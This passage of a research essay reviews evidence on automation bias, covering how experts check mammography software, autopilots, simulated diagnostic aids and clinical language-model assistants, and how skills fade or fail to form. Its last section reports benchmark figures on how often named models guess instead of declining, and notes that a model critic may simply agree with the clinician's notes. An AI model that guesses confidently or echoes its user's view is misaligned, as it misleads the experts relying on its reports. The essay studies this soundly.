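The evidence on certainty is harder to interpret. People missed the fewest cancers overall when "Cancer Present" appeared only on suspicious images, and false alarms did not differ significantly. But the definite wording also widened the gap in misses between flagged and unflagged cancers, which is Patterson and Kunar's measure of over-reliance. The study had no group without messages, so the wider gap could mean that people missed more of the unflagged cancers or that they found more of the flagged ones.

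In the experiment with "Cancer Likely" on some images, participants missed flagged cancers more often than unflagged ones, and Patterson and Kunar could not explain why. Across all four experiments, the choice between definite and cautious wording had no significant overall effect on misses (p = 0.19). The case for leaving out "Cancer Absent" is therefore stronger than the case for "Cancer Present", and both need testing on radiologists, who see far fewer cancers than these participants did and know much more about them.

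### How general is the pattern?

*Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2011) reviewed 74 studies, selected from 13,821 papers, to find out how common automation bias is and what reduces it. A longer version of the review, *Automation Bias and Prescribing Decision Support* (Goddard, 2012), pooled four medical experiments that included a group without the aid. People made the wrong decision in 54 percent of cases when the aid gave wrong advice and in 42 percent when they had no aid. The pooled estimate is that wrong advice increased the risk of a wrong decision by 26 percent (95 percent confidence interval 11 to 44).

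Three of the four experiments involved electrocardiograms, the traces that doctors use to diagnose heart problems. In one, 17 of 56 junior doctors who received a wrong computer reading recommended an urgent procedure to restore blood flow to the heart, compared with 5 of 49 who had only the trace.

The review's remedies include making advice less prominent on the screen, updating the aid's confidence with each piece of advice, and providing information instead of recommendations. In Goddard's fuller account, only one study supports each remedy, so together they are not broad support for making advice easier to check. Two of the three studies are the icing experiments by Sarter and her colleagues. The third found that people were more likely to follow wrong advice when it was displayed prominently. That could be because prominent advice is more persuasive, whether or not it is harder to check.

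Information without a recommendation can also mislead experts, even when it improves their answers overall. In another study that Goddard reviews, clinicians answered 29 percent of questions correctly on their own and 50 percent after searching an online information system. But in 7 percent of cases they replaced a right answer with a wrong one, which means they gave up almost a quarter of the answers they had first got right.

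Other reviews fit better with the idea that experts catch fewer errors when checking takes more effort. Lyell and Coiera found automation bias in single tasks when the answer was complicated to check. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, linked complacency to having several tasks that compete for attention. A check can be hard because it takes many steps, or because the expert has to neglect another task to do it.

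Lyell, Coiera and Magrabi measured checking more directly in an experiment on electronic prescribing. Participants spent a smaller share of their time verifying that a prescription was safe when the software provided alerts. When the software was wrong, those who checked less made more errors. *Check the box!* reports a similar link between checking and the quality of hiring decisions. These links don't prove that more checking would have prevented the errors, since careful people may both check more and decide better.

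There is also evidence that making checks easy isn't enough. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* describes experiments in which people followed wrong advice after opening information that showed it was wrong. These people have a low *d* in the inequality because they make the check but don't take in the result. The paper also concludes that attempts to reduce automation bias, including reminders to verify, have had little success so far.

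The simulated flights by Skitka and colleagues are an even harder case for the theory. Students could check the monitor with a glance at the gauges, but they still missed many of the events it failed to announce. Perhaps even a glance took too much attention from the joystick task, or perhaps the students didn't care enough about a pretend aircraft. A better explanation may be that they had to remember to look. With radar overlay on a ship, a mismatch between the two coastlines appears on the screen the officer is already using. Raw data is probably most useful when experts can see that it disagrees with the aid without having to search.

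### Explanations for learning and accountability

Judging explanations only by the share of errors experts catch would be unfair. Fok and Weld limit their argument to decisions about individual cases, and accept that explanations may be better suited to finding faults in a model, auditing it and complying with regulations. An engineer who compares a thousand heatmaps from software that detects pneumonia might discover that it often relies on something outside the lungs, even though a single heatmap can't establish whether a patient has the disease. Fixing that fault would reduce the number of errors reaching clinicians, even if they didn't catch a larger share of the rest.

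People affected by a decision may also be owed reasons. Fok and Weld cite the "right to explanation" in the European Union's data protection law. Someone refused a loan could learn from an explanation that the bank had their income wrong, even though nobody can verify whether they would have repaid the money.

The argument that experts can learn from a model is plausible but has less evidence behind it. If a model is much better than the experts and the patterns it has found can be explained to them, they might learn to recognise those patterns themselves. But the Finnish accountants hardly ever opened their software's explanations, and automatic explanations had at most a weak effect on the junior insolvency specialists who used INSOLVE.

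These purposes can call for different explanations. An auditor needs a faithful one, which accurately describes how the software reached its answer. An expert checking a single case doesn't, because a path through a maze, for example, is just as easy to test however the software found it. Faithful explanations can also do harm while an expert is deciding, since people tend to trust an answer more when it is explained, even if it is wrong. A hospital could store these explanations for its auditors and show clinicians only evidence that helps them test the answer. Explanations meant for teaching could appear after the clinician has recorded a decision, so that they can't influence it toward a wrong answer.

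## Can training, accountability and unaided work keep experts checking?

An accurate aid gives experts little reason to check it, and evidence that takes seconds to check doesn't help an expert who has stopped looking at it. Someone who handles 50 cases a day with an aid that is wrong once in 1,000 cases will see about one error a month. If the aid is wrong once in 100,000 cases, they may see four or five errors in a career, and they will learn of each one only if they catch it or somebody reports it later.

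A more reliable aid can be safer even if experts catch a smaller share of its errors. If the aid is wrong in a share *e* of cases and the expert catches a share *k* of those errors, the share of cases that end in an uncaught error is *e*·(1 − *k*). Halving *e* from 2 to 1 percent gains nothing if *k* falls from 70 to 40 percent, but cutting *e* to 0.2 percent is an improvement even if the expert stops checking. The worst case is an aid that is reliable enough that people stop checking it but still wrong fairly often.

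### Rare errors are easier to miss

People are more likely to miss things they rarely find, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested this in a working breast-screening service. Over nine months, they added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 normal ones to the routine work of 14 radiologists, none of whom reported recognising the added cases. This raised the share of cases with cancer from about 0.3 to 1 percent. The radiologists missed 30 percent of the added cancers. Nine months later, six of them read all 100 cases in one sitting and missed 12 percent on average. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that had been missed during routine screening.

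The second reading took place in a laboratory, so rarity wasn't the only difference. But Evans and colleagues point out that the radiologists should have tried at least as hard when they thought the patients were real. The images also carried computer-aided detection marks, which evidently didn't remove the effect.

In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much more willing to answer that nothing was there, by about 1.8 standard deviations, but remained about as good at telling a target from its surroundings. Professionals did not differ reliably from novices. The direction of the shift is hardly in doubt, but its size is probably exaggerated, since smaller studies reported larger effects, which often means that studies with weak results went unpublished.

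Some kinds of target can be far rarer than targets in general. Mitroff and Biggs, in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, analysed millions of searches from a mobile game in which players screen luggage. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 92 percent of the illegal items that appeared more than 1 percent of the time, but only 27 percent of those that appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time. Players have less at stake than real screeners, but the gap is very large.

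An aid's errors are rare targets of this kind. If five women in 1,000 have cancer and the software fails to mark one cancer in ten, about one case in 2,000 will contain an unmarked cancer.

### Practising with an aid that fails

If experts stop checking an aid because they expect to find no errors, seeing it make some might change that expectation. Psychologists in Berlin tested this in a series of experiments where engineering students managed the air supply of a simulated spacecraft. When something broke, an aid raised an alarm and named the fault. The students could check its diagnosis by opening a few readings, such as tank levels and gas flows.

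In an experiment published in 2008, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey showed some students wrong diagnoses from a decision aid during training and only warned the others that the aid could fail. The students who had seen wrong diagnoses checked later diagnoses more thoroughly. But about a fifth of the participants still followed a wrong diagnosis in the test, according to *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012).

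Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey tested a different kind of failure in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*. During training, some students used an aid that gave no alarm for two of ten faults. The others received a warning and used an aid that made no errors.

| Error in the later test | Warning only | Warning and missed alarms in training |
|---|---|---|
| Overlooked the first fault without an alarm | 80% | 18% |
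| Overlooked the second fault without an alarm | 22% | 18% |
| Followed a wrong diagnosis | about 74% | about 74% |

With only 23 students, these percentages are rough, but the pattern is clear. Training on missed alarms made students watch the system during quiet periods but did not make them test a diagnosis. The earlier training on wrong diagnoses did not make people watch the system during quiet periods. A hospital that trained radiologists on cancers the tool had failed to mark should therefore not expect them to become better at rejecting a wrong grade.

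The warned students also learned about as much from a single missed alarm during the test as the others had learned from the training. But people can learn from an error only if they find out about it. In the simulation, a missed fault soon becomes obvious because the cabin air goes wrong. A radiologist may hear about a missed cancer two years later or never, and the Finnish accountants believed their software had made no mistakes.

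Manzey and colleagues had 88 students work with the aid until it gave a wrong diagnosis, after either five or 20 correct ones. Half the students had also received a wrong diagnosis at the start. Two of those 44 followed the final wrong diagnosis, compared with nine of the 44 who had not seen the aid fail before. The number of correct diagnoses made no significant difference. Among the students given 20 correct diagnoses, those who had seen an early failure gradually came to trust the aid again, but they still opened 97 percent of the readings they needed, compared with 92 percent for the others.

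The result depends on a difference of seven people, and the longest session lasted two hours. Nobody knows whether one bad experience would keep a pharmacist checking for a year. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, which Manzey co-wrote, concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. The Berlin results fit that conclusion if "prevent" means "eliminate", because the failures reduced errors but did not end them.

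### Looking without taking it in

Training people to check may not be enough, because another of the Berlin experiments found that they can open the right readings and still miss the error. After 18 correct diagnoses, the aid gave 42 students a wrong one, and 18 of them followed it. Of 14 students who worked without the aid, 13 identified the same fault correctly. Yet 11 of the 18 who followed the aid had opened every reading they needed to see that it was wrong. Students who caught the error spent longer than usual on readings that contradicted the aid, while those who missed it did not.

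Manzey and colleagues stopped the simulation in the 88-student experiment as soon as each student had made the final decision, and asked what the readings had shown. Eleven students had followed the aid's wrong diagnosis. Six of them hadn't opened all the necessary readings. Four had opened them but couldn't report them correctly. Three of these four recalled the normal nitrogen flow that the wrong diagnosis implied, when the flow was much lower. Only one student knew that the readings contradicted the aid and followed it anyway.

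Four people are too few to establish how common this is. But the finding is a problem for managers who monitor checking by counting clicks or signatures, because someone who took in nothing can still produce a complete record. The hourly position plots on the *Royal Majesty* were a record of this kind. Asking experts to write down what a reading shows before they see what the aid expects would be a stricter test, though it would take some time.

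### Planted errors in real work

Airports make rare targets appear more often through threat image projection, which many countries require (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026, *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*). Software adds a picture of a gun or an explosive to the X-ray image of a passenger's real bag. When the screener reports the threat, the system immediately reveals that it was fictitious. In the United States, screeners whose monthly score falls below a set standard have to take remedial training.

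The system measures the share of fictitious threats that each screener detects. It can't measure how many real ones get through, and it tests only for threats that someone thought to include in its library. Some evidence suggests that it also improves detection. Becker and colleagues cite research in which detection rates rose at airports that adopted the system but not at others, and screeners found the work more engaging. American performance data are secret, so outside researchers can't tell how large the benefit is.

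Becker and colleagues tested the idea on students who searched for a letter T among Ls, with a T on one screen in ten. Planting extra Ts, and pointing them out afterwards, helped the students find more of the real ones. In a second experiment they searched for either a T or an O. When every planted target was the same letter, the students got better at finding that letter but not the other. Eye tracking in a third experiment suggested that this was because the planted targets drew the students' gaze towards similar shapes. There was no sign that students inspected more of the screen.

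Planted errors therefore seem to have as narrow an effect as the Berlin training. That is a serious limitation, because the errors an organisation most wants its experts to catch may be ones nobody has anticipated. Becker and colleagues note that more varied examples might help, since people can search for a category such as weapons as well as for a shape. The letters they used had almost nothing in common, which made them a harsh test of transfer.

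In the pooled studies by Caruso and colleagues, telling people after every case whether they had been right made the low-prevalence effect larger, probably because most of the feedback confirmed that nothing was there. Feedback given only on planted targets reminds people that targets exist. A burst of frequent targets may have a similar benefit. Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* describes an experiment in which newly trained screeners were better at finding weapons in a set of bags that contained many, and stayed better when weapons became rare again.

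Hospitals could plant cases too, as Evans and colleagues suggest, to audit their radiologists. To plant theirs, Evans and colleagues had to invent names and medical histories and stop the reports from becoming official. An audit of automation bias would also have to use cancers that the hospital's own software had missed, shown with the software's real output. Planting cancers that the software marks correctly would not test for that bias, and might even teach radiologists that the marks are reliable.

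Such an audit could measure a department's miss rate but would be too slow to measure one radiologist's. With 50 planted cancers, a miss rate of 30 percent has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. Estimating one radiologist's rate to within 10 points would take about 80 planted cancers. Evans and colleagues planted between three and four per radiologist in nine months, and at that pace, reaching 80 would take about 17 years.

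Planting more cases would speed this up, but could also make radiologists recall more healthy women. In the experiment, false alarms on the normal cases rose from 20 to 27 percent when cancers were common, although this could have been chance. If planted cases caused the full rise in both detection and false alarms, then for every 1,000 women screened, five of them with cancer, radiologists would find about 0.9 more cancers and recall about 70 more healthy women. No realistic number of planted cases would have so large an effect, but a screening programme should still monitor its recall rate as closely as its cancer detection rate.

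Planting errors works best when the correct answer is known and someone can remove the error before it does harm. A tax firm could put errors into draft returns and remove them before filing. Shifting a ship's displayed position at sea would be reckless, so navigators would have to encounter that error in a simulator.

### Accountability, workload and time pressure

Holding people accountable for their decisions is cheaper than any of these measures, and it has worked in the laboratory. In an experiment published in 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick made students accountable for different aspects of their performance on a simulated flight task. Those accountable for overall performance or decision accuracy made fewer omission and commission errors.

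Airline pilots responded differently. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that imposing accountability did not significantly change how pilots performed in simulated flights where the automation sometimes failed. Pilots who said they felt accountable for how they used the automation did check it more often and made fewer errors. But the researchers made this comparison afterwards, and conscientious people may be more likely both to feel accountable and to check. Professional pilots can already lose their licences or their lives by flying badly, so an experimenter's extra demand may have added little. Extra accountability would probably add little for radiologists too, and legal responsibility didn't keep the Finnish accountants checking.

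What people have to justify also matters. One audit firm made managers explain why they hadn't used an AI tool, which puts the burden on whoever disagrees with the software. Asking experts to explain their decisions in a random sample of cases, whether or not they agreed with the tool, would avoid this.

Even an expert who feels responsible needs time to check. Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh showed in 1993 that people were good at noticing when an automated engine monitor failed if they had nothing else to do, but missed many failures when they also had to track a target and manage fuel. In the Berlin simulation, students opened 98 percent of the necessary readings when a diagnosis took two readings to test, and 91 percent when testing it also meant intervening in the system. Students with the most automated aid skipped most of these interventions. That aid did all the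 repair work, and they seem to have fallen out of the habit of operating the controls.

The evidence on time pressure is less clear. In 2024, Emely Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in tissue images, with and without AI advice. The experts gave up a correct estimate after wrong advice in 7 percent of cases. Time pressure didn't make this more frequent, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger. Experts could also check less well if a hospital uses the time an aid saves to give them more patients.

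### Which skills fade?

None of these measures helps an expert who checks carefully but can no longer recognise a wrong answer. In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues studied this problem in 16 airline pilots, who flew a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. Their hand-flying skills were mostly intact, even among those who said they rarely practised them. They had more trouble with the mental tasks of manual flight, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display, working out the next step in the route and recognising a failed instrument. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was on tended to do worse at these tasks.

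The study had no measurements from before the pilots used automation, so it can't show how much skill they had lost. But the weak skills were the ones a pilot needs to notice that the computer is wrong. In 2013 the US aviation regulator had encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand when conditions allowed. If Casner and colleagues are right, an hour of hand-flying with the map display on practises the skill that was still adequate rather than the weak ones.

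In medicine, the fall in unaided adenoma detection that Sánchez reviewed, from 28.4 to 22.4 percent, comes from a 2025 study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues. The study covered 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres, and compared 795 unaided examinations from the three months before the centres introduced AI with 648 from the three months after. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for recorded differences between the patients.

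Critics noted that the total number of colonoscopies, with and without AI, nearly doubled over the same period to 1,382, so the doctors may have been tired or rushed. The study also reported that examinations with the AI found an adenoma in 25.3 percent of patients, a lower rate than the same doctors had achieved without it a few months earlier. Since such software normally raises detection, something else had probably changed, perhaps the patients or the pace of work. A loss of skill could explain the figure only if it was large enough to cancel the software's benefit.

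Doctors who have done more than 2,000 colonoscopies are also unlikely to forget how to recognise a polyp in three months. They may instead have got used to the software pointing polyps out, and searched less actively when it was off. A few weeks without the software might reverse that habit. The Norwegian trial by Pedersen and colleagues found no such drop but was a weak test, so the size of the effect is still uncertain and could be zero.

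The Berlin experiments give a small hint that people keep the skills they go on using while they work with an aid. After two hours with the aid, students diagnosed faults by hand faster than before, because they had been testing diagnoses all along. Those whose aid had also stabilised the cabin showed no such improvement at stabilising it themselves, while the others got much better.

### What does unaided work cost?

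An obvious remedy is to switch the aid off now and then. If the aid is better than the expert alone, however, someone pays for the practice. Suppose doctors work without it on a share *u* of cases, the aid improves results by *b* percentage points on average, and practice raises the catch rate by Δ*k* on the share *e* of cases where the aid is wrong. Counting all errors equally, unaided work pays for itself if

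(1 − *u*)·*e*·Δ*k* > *u*·*b*.

In the colonoscopy trial with 685 patients, software raised the share of examinations that found an adenoma by 14.4 points. Doing one examination in ten without it would lower that share by 1.44 points, so about 14 fewer patients in every 1,000 would have an adenoma found. If the software missed something important in 5 percent of patients, the unaided practice would have to raise the share of those misses that doctors catch by 32 points to make up for the loss. If it did so in 1 percent, no improvement would be enough.

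Keeping doctors ready for a breakdown doesn't justify unaided practice either. Even if practice prevented the whole six-point fall seen in Poland, the software would have to be out of action about a quarter of the time for the practice to be worthwhile. Practice would be easier to justify if lost skill also makes doctors worse when the software is on, as the Polish figure of 25.3 percent might suggest. A loss of 1.6 points across all the aided examinations would then be enough. The decision therefore depends more on how doctors perform with the software on, although studies of skill erosion usually measure performance with the aid off.

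Experts can get some unaided practice without making patients worse off. A radiologist who records a reading before switching on the AI works unaided and still gets the AI's second opinion. Pilots can fly by hand in clear weather with the autopilot ready. In an essay for medical educators, Warm proposes that trainee nurse anaesthetists run simulations in which the automatic controller sometimes loses its data, then discuss which signs should have made them take over. He also proposes that students write a patient's notes before comparing them with a language model's version.

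Trainees have more reason to work unaided than established experts do, because they have decades to use what they learn and no earlier skill to fall back on. Their practice can harm current patients while the benefit goes to future ones, as in medical training generally. Supervision limits the harm, as long as the supervisor learned to do the work without the aid.

Measuring skill can also harm patients. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall as large as the Polish one, researchers would need about 820 unaided examinations before the software is introduced and 820 after. If the software adds 14.4 points, about 118 patients in the second group would go home with an adenoma that it would have helped to find. Testing doctors on recorded colonoscopies with known polyps would avoid this harm, and the recordings could include polyps the software misses, but they can't show whether a doctor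 would have steered the camera behind the right fold.

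## Which protective features carry over to language-model assistants?

Mammography software only marks X-rays and an autopilot only steers a ship, but a doctor can ask the same language model to suggest a diagnosis, summarise a patient's record and write a referral letter. The doctor could do each of these tasks alone, so researchers can still compare aided work with unaided work. However, language models go wrong in different ways from the earlier aids.

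An expert's experience of a language model on one task is a poor guide to its reliability on another. Suppose a doctor gives a model 100 tasks in a week. Ninety are letters and summaries, of which the model gets 1 percent wrong, and ten are difficult diagnoses, of which it gets 20 percent wrong. Even a doctor who notices every error will count only about three, and may conclude that the model is wrong 3 percent of the time. If the doctor uses that figure for *p*, the estimated chance of an error, in the inequality *p*·*d*·*H* > *c*, checking a diagnosis will seem worth about a seventh of the time it deserves.

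A language model's prose is equally fluent whether it is right or wrong. The model writes by repeatedly choosing a likely next word, and a false sentence can be as likely as a true one, so most of its errors come with no warning sign. Asking the model for its reasons may not help users catch these errors. *AI Consilium* (2026), which tests language models as a source of second opinions in medicine, cites a study in which explanations made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis, even though the explanations contained errors.

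Language models' errors also don't follow a stable pattern. The Finnish accountants' software applied the same depreciation rule to every asset, so anyone who found a mistake could have looked for it in the other accounts. A language model may answer a question correctly and then get it wrong when the user words it differently. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how staff at Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, Kenya, changed which problems their model treated as serious by rewriting its instructions and adding examples. Suppliers also replace their models every few months, so what an expert has learned about one version's mistakes may not apply to the next.

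### Wrong advice, with and without a baseline

In a 2025 randomised trial, Qazi and colleagues asked 44 physicians in Pakistan to diagnose six written cases in 75 minutes (*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*). All the physicians had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. Besides their usual resources, they had recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, which they were free to ignore. For half of the physicians, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

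Physicians given unaltered advice scored 84.9 percent for diagnostic reasoning, and those given partly wrong advice scored 73.3 percent. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 points (95 percent confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the two groups did equally well on the three cases where both had unaltered advice, the gap on the three with wrong advice was about 28 points. But the physicians didn't simply copy the model. Their first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5 percent of cases in the first group and 76.1 percent in the second. Under the same assumption, the second group still put the right diagnosis first in about 62 percent of the cases with wrong advice.

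The trial had no unaided group, so it can't show how much harm the wrong advice did. The 28 points are the gap between scores with right advice and scores with wrong advice, which is *g* + *l* in the break-even rule. The wrong advice could have lowered scores by anywhere from 0 to 28 points, depending on how much the right advice raised them. An earlier trial by Goh and colleagues, which *AI Consilium* summarises, found that access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning. That would suggest a small *g* and a large *l*, but the earlier trial tested different physicians on different cases, so it can't replace the missing baseline.

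In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) recorded every participant's own answers as a baseline. Forty-six dermatology physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions about skin disease. After answering each question, they saw the answer from CORA, a language-model system that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports and cites what it finds. They judged whether the citations supported CORA's answer and could then change their own.

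The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. The published counts let readers separate the decisions in which CORA was right from those in which it was wrong.

| CORA's answer | Decisions | Physician correct before | Physician correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 644 | 73% | 90% |
| Wrong | 92 | 52% | 34% |
| All | 736 | 71% | 83% |

The physicians therefore lost about 18 points from seeing a wrong answer, slightly more than the 16 they gained from a right one. CORA would have to be right about 53 percent of the time to help on average. It was right 88 percent of the time, so the physicians benefited a lot even though they became worse at catching its errors.

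Rejecting correct advice caused more of the final errors than following wrong advice did. Of the 128 final answers that were wrong, 61 came from physicians who had rejected a correct answer from CORA, and 17 from physicians who gave up a correct answer after seeing a wrong one. In another 44, the physician's first answer and CORA's answer were both wrong, and reading the cited sources didn't lead any of those physicians to the right answer. In the last six, physicians abandoned a correct answer that CORA had also given. If physicians had been a tenth less willing to switch, they would have kept about two more correct answers but missed about 11 corrections, so simply making them more sceptical would have increased errors.

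The exam-style questions came from public collections, and the language model, Llama-4 Scout, is well behind current models. A better model would be wrong less often, which would probably help physicians more overall but might also lead them to catch a smaller share of its errors.

### A critic in Nairobi's clinics

Penda's clinics have provided the closest test of a language model as a critic. Clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a supervised internship, diagnose and treat most patients there without a doctor. Penda's tool, AI Consult, uses GPT-4o to read the clinician's notes each time the clinician moves on from an important field such as the diagnosis. It shows a green tick if it finds nothing of concern and a yellow bell for a moderate concern, which the clinician can open or ignore. A serious concern triggers a red pop-up, which the clinician must acknowledge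 before continuing but can overrule. An earlier version ran only when clinicians requested it, which they did in about 60 percent of visits.

In early 2025 Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians. Korom and colleagues compared 39,849 visits. OpenAI funded the study, and several of the researchers work for OpenAI or Penda. Outside physicians rated a random sample of the records without knowing which clinicians had the tool. In the main study period, clinicians with the tool made 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors. The published figures imply that diagnostic errors occurred in about 29 percent of visits with the tool and 35 percent without it, and treatment errors in about 49 percent with it and 57 percent without.

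At first clinicians took little notice of the alerts. Penda also ran the model on the notes of clinicians who did not have the tool, without showing them the results, so it could count the red alerts they would have received. At the start, 35 to 40 percent of visits ended with a serious concern unresolved, whether or not the clinician had the tool. Penda then sped up the software, had respected colleagues coach the others, and showed clinicians how their unresolved alerts compared with those of their peers. The share fell to 20 percent among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40 percent among those without it. Clinicians without the tool didn't get the coaching either, so the coaching may account for some of the difference.

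Clinicians with the tool also seemed to make fewer mistakes before it intervened, the opposite of what skill erosion would produce. The share of visits in which the model's first comment on some part of the notes was red fell from 45 to 35 percent, while it stayed between 45 and 50 percent for the other clinicians. But these ratings came from the model rather than the outside physicians, and missing vital signs were enough to trigger a red alert, so part of the improvement may be fuller notes. To find out whether its clinicians now diagnose better on their own, Penda could switch the tool off for a few weeks and have physicians rate the visits.

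The ratings also show how much a clinician can safely infer when the critic gives no warning. The table gives the share of visits in which the outside physicians found an error, grouped by the last colour the model gave that part of the notes.

| Part of the visit | Red | Yellow | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 33% | 23% | 15% |
| Tests ordered | 29% | 33% | 31% |
| Diagnosis | 46% | 35% | 21% |
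| Treatment | 68% | 54% | 34% |

Errors were less likely when the diagnosis had a green tick, but the physicians still found errors in a fifth of those visits. For tests, the colour was unrelated to whether there was an error. The physicians often disagreed about what counted as an error, so some of the errors under a green tick may be differences of opinion. But that disagreement can't explain why the colours were informative for diagnoses but not for tests. A clinician who sees a green tick on both has no way to tell that the one for tests is less informative.

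*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reports a randomised trial that began in the same network in April 2025. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients treated by 103 clinical officers, about half of whom had the tool. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2 percent of patients whose clinician had the tool and 2.0 percent of the others. After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and clinicians, the estimated odds of treatment failure were lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77, 95 percent confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08), but the difference could easily be due to chance. The tool did improve the clinicians' recorded decisions. Experts were more likely to consider the diagnosis (odds ratio 1.74) and the treatment plan (1.71) appropriate when the clinician had the tool.

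Treatment failures were so rare that the trial could have detected only a large benefit. The trial also started four days after the earlier study ended, so some clinicians in the control group may already have learned from the tool. Averages can also obscure individual cases that matter a great deal to a family. Michigan Public (2026) describes a clinical officer who credits the tool with helping her detect signs of a heart defect in a baby she says she would otherwise have sent home.

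The experts in the trial reviewed 1,000 red alerts and considered 92 percent of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5 percent of cases, partly in 57.3 percent and not at all in 23.2 percent. The experts thought the clinician's response was unjustified in 716 cases. The clinician followed none of the advice in at most 232 of these, and so followed some of it in at least 484. Clinicians typically seem to have fixed part of the problem and left the rest.

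These figures don't measure how often clinicians caught the critic's own errors. Forty-two of the 1,000 alerts were unsafe or inappropriate to some degree, and a catch rate estimated from 42 cases would have a margin of error of about 15 percentage points. To test whether clinicians reject bad alerts, researchers would have to plant some, which would be safe only with invented patients.

### Programmers learning with an assistant

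Penda's clinicians already knew how to do the work that the model commented on, but Shen and Tamkin tested people who were still learning in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026). They gave 52 experienced Python programmers two short tasks that required Trio, a library (a collection of ready-made code) that none of them had used before. A randomly chosen half could use a chat assistant based on GPT-4o, which could see their code and write complete solutions. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

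Programmers who had used AI averaged 50 percent on the quiz, and those who hadn't averaged 67 percent, according to Techzine's *AI coding tools hinder skill development, research shows*. (The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is 15 percentage points instead of 17.) The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill programmers need to catch a model's mistakes. People without the assistant ran into more errors during the tasks and had to work out the causes themselves. The assistant didn't make people significantly faster, partly because some of them spent up to 11 minutes composing questions.

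Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they had worked.

| Use of the assistant | People | Average minutes | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked a few questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Had it find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 | 65% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 | 68% |
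| Had it write code, then asked questions about the code | 2 | 24 | 86% |

The 12 people in the first three rows averaged 33 percent. The 12 in the last three averaged 69 percent, about the same as people who had worked without AI. Most of these 12 took only a few minutes longer than those who had the assistant write everything. This suggests that using the assistant preserves learning when people use it to understand the work rather than to avoid it. However, the participants chose how to use it, and someone curious enough to ask how Trio works might have done well on the quiz anyway. Randomly assigning people to these ways of working would show whether they caused the difference in scores, but it would need more than two people in a group.

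The experiment measured a failure to learn, not a decline in a skill people already had. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains why nobody knows how widespread either problem is. Experiments can measure what people learn, but they are small. Usage records cover millions of people but don't include what those people could do without AI.

### What the evidence supports so far

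| Protective feature | Direct evidence with language models? | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Expert commits first | Yes | Many errors still get through |
| Critic role | Yes | Fewer clinician errors, but no measure of how people handle the critic's errors |
| Visible failure | On the models, hardly any on users | Several leading models often guess |
| Cheap checking | Yes, for citations | Helps on average, backfires on some wrong answers |
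| Independent source | Very little | Having one available is not enough |
| Regular unaided work | Yes, for learners only | Aids learning, untested in established experts |

The physicians studied by Chanda and colleagues all recorded an answer before they saw CORA's, yet they still gave up 17 of the 48 correct answers that CORA contradicted. This suggests that recording an answer first isn't enough protection on its own. The experiment can't show whether the order matters, because no one saw CORA's answer first. A 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, summarised in *AI Consilium*, compared the two orders and found that clinicians made better diagnoses with the AI than with conventional resources, whether it gave the first opinion or the second. But these results are averages, so the evidence for committing to an answer first still comes mainly from mammography.

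Unlike mammography software, a language model gives answers that depend on the wording of the request, so an expert who types "I think this is pneumonia" may get agreement instead of a second opinion. Experts can avoid this by recording their answer where the model can't read it. That doesn't work when the model is used as a critic, because it has to read the expert's answer to comment on it. If the model tends to agree with what it reads, it will fail to flag some errors that it would have avoided by working on the case from scratch. Penda could test for this by having the model diagnose a sample of patients without seeing the clinician's diagnosis, then comparing the results with the colours it gave as a critic.

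The evidence for the critic role is otherwise the strongest of the six, because it comes from ordinary practice and includes unaided clinicians. But it covers only the expert's errors. The argument that a critic also limits the damage from its own errors, because the expert has already done the work, still rests on evidence from the blood bank.

### Models that guess and models that leave things out

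An expert can respond sensibly to an aid that admits it has failed. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, measures how often models admit failure with AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge that penalises wrong answers and lets models decline to answer. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, at its maximum effort setting, guessed instead of declining on 59 percent of the questions it couldn't answer correctly. In late October, the figure was 50 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4 percent for Gemini 4 Argon.

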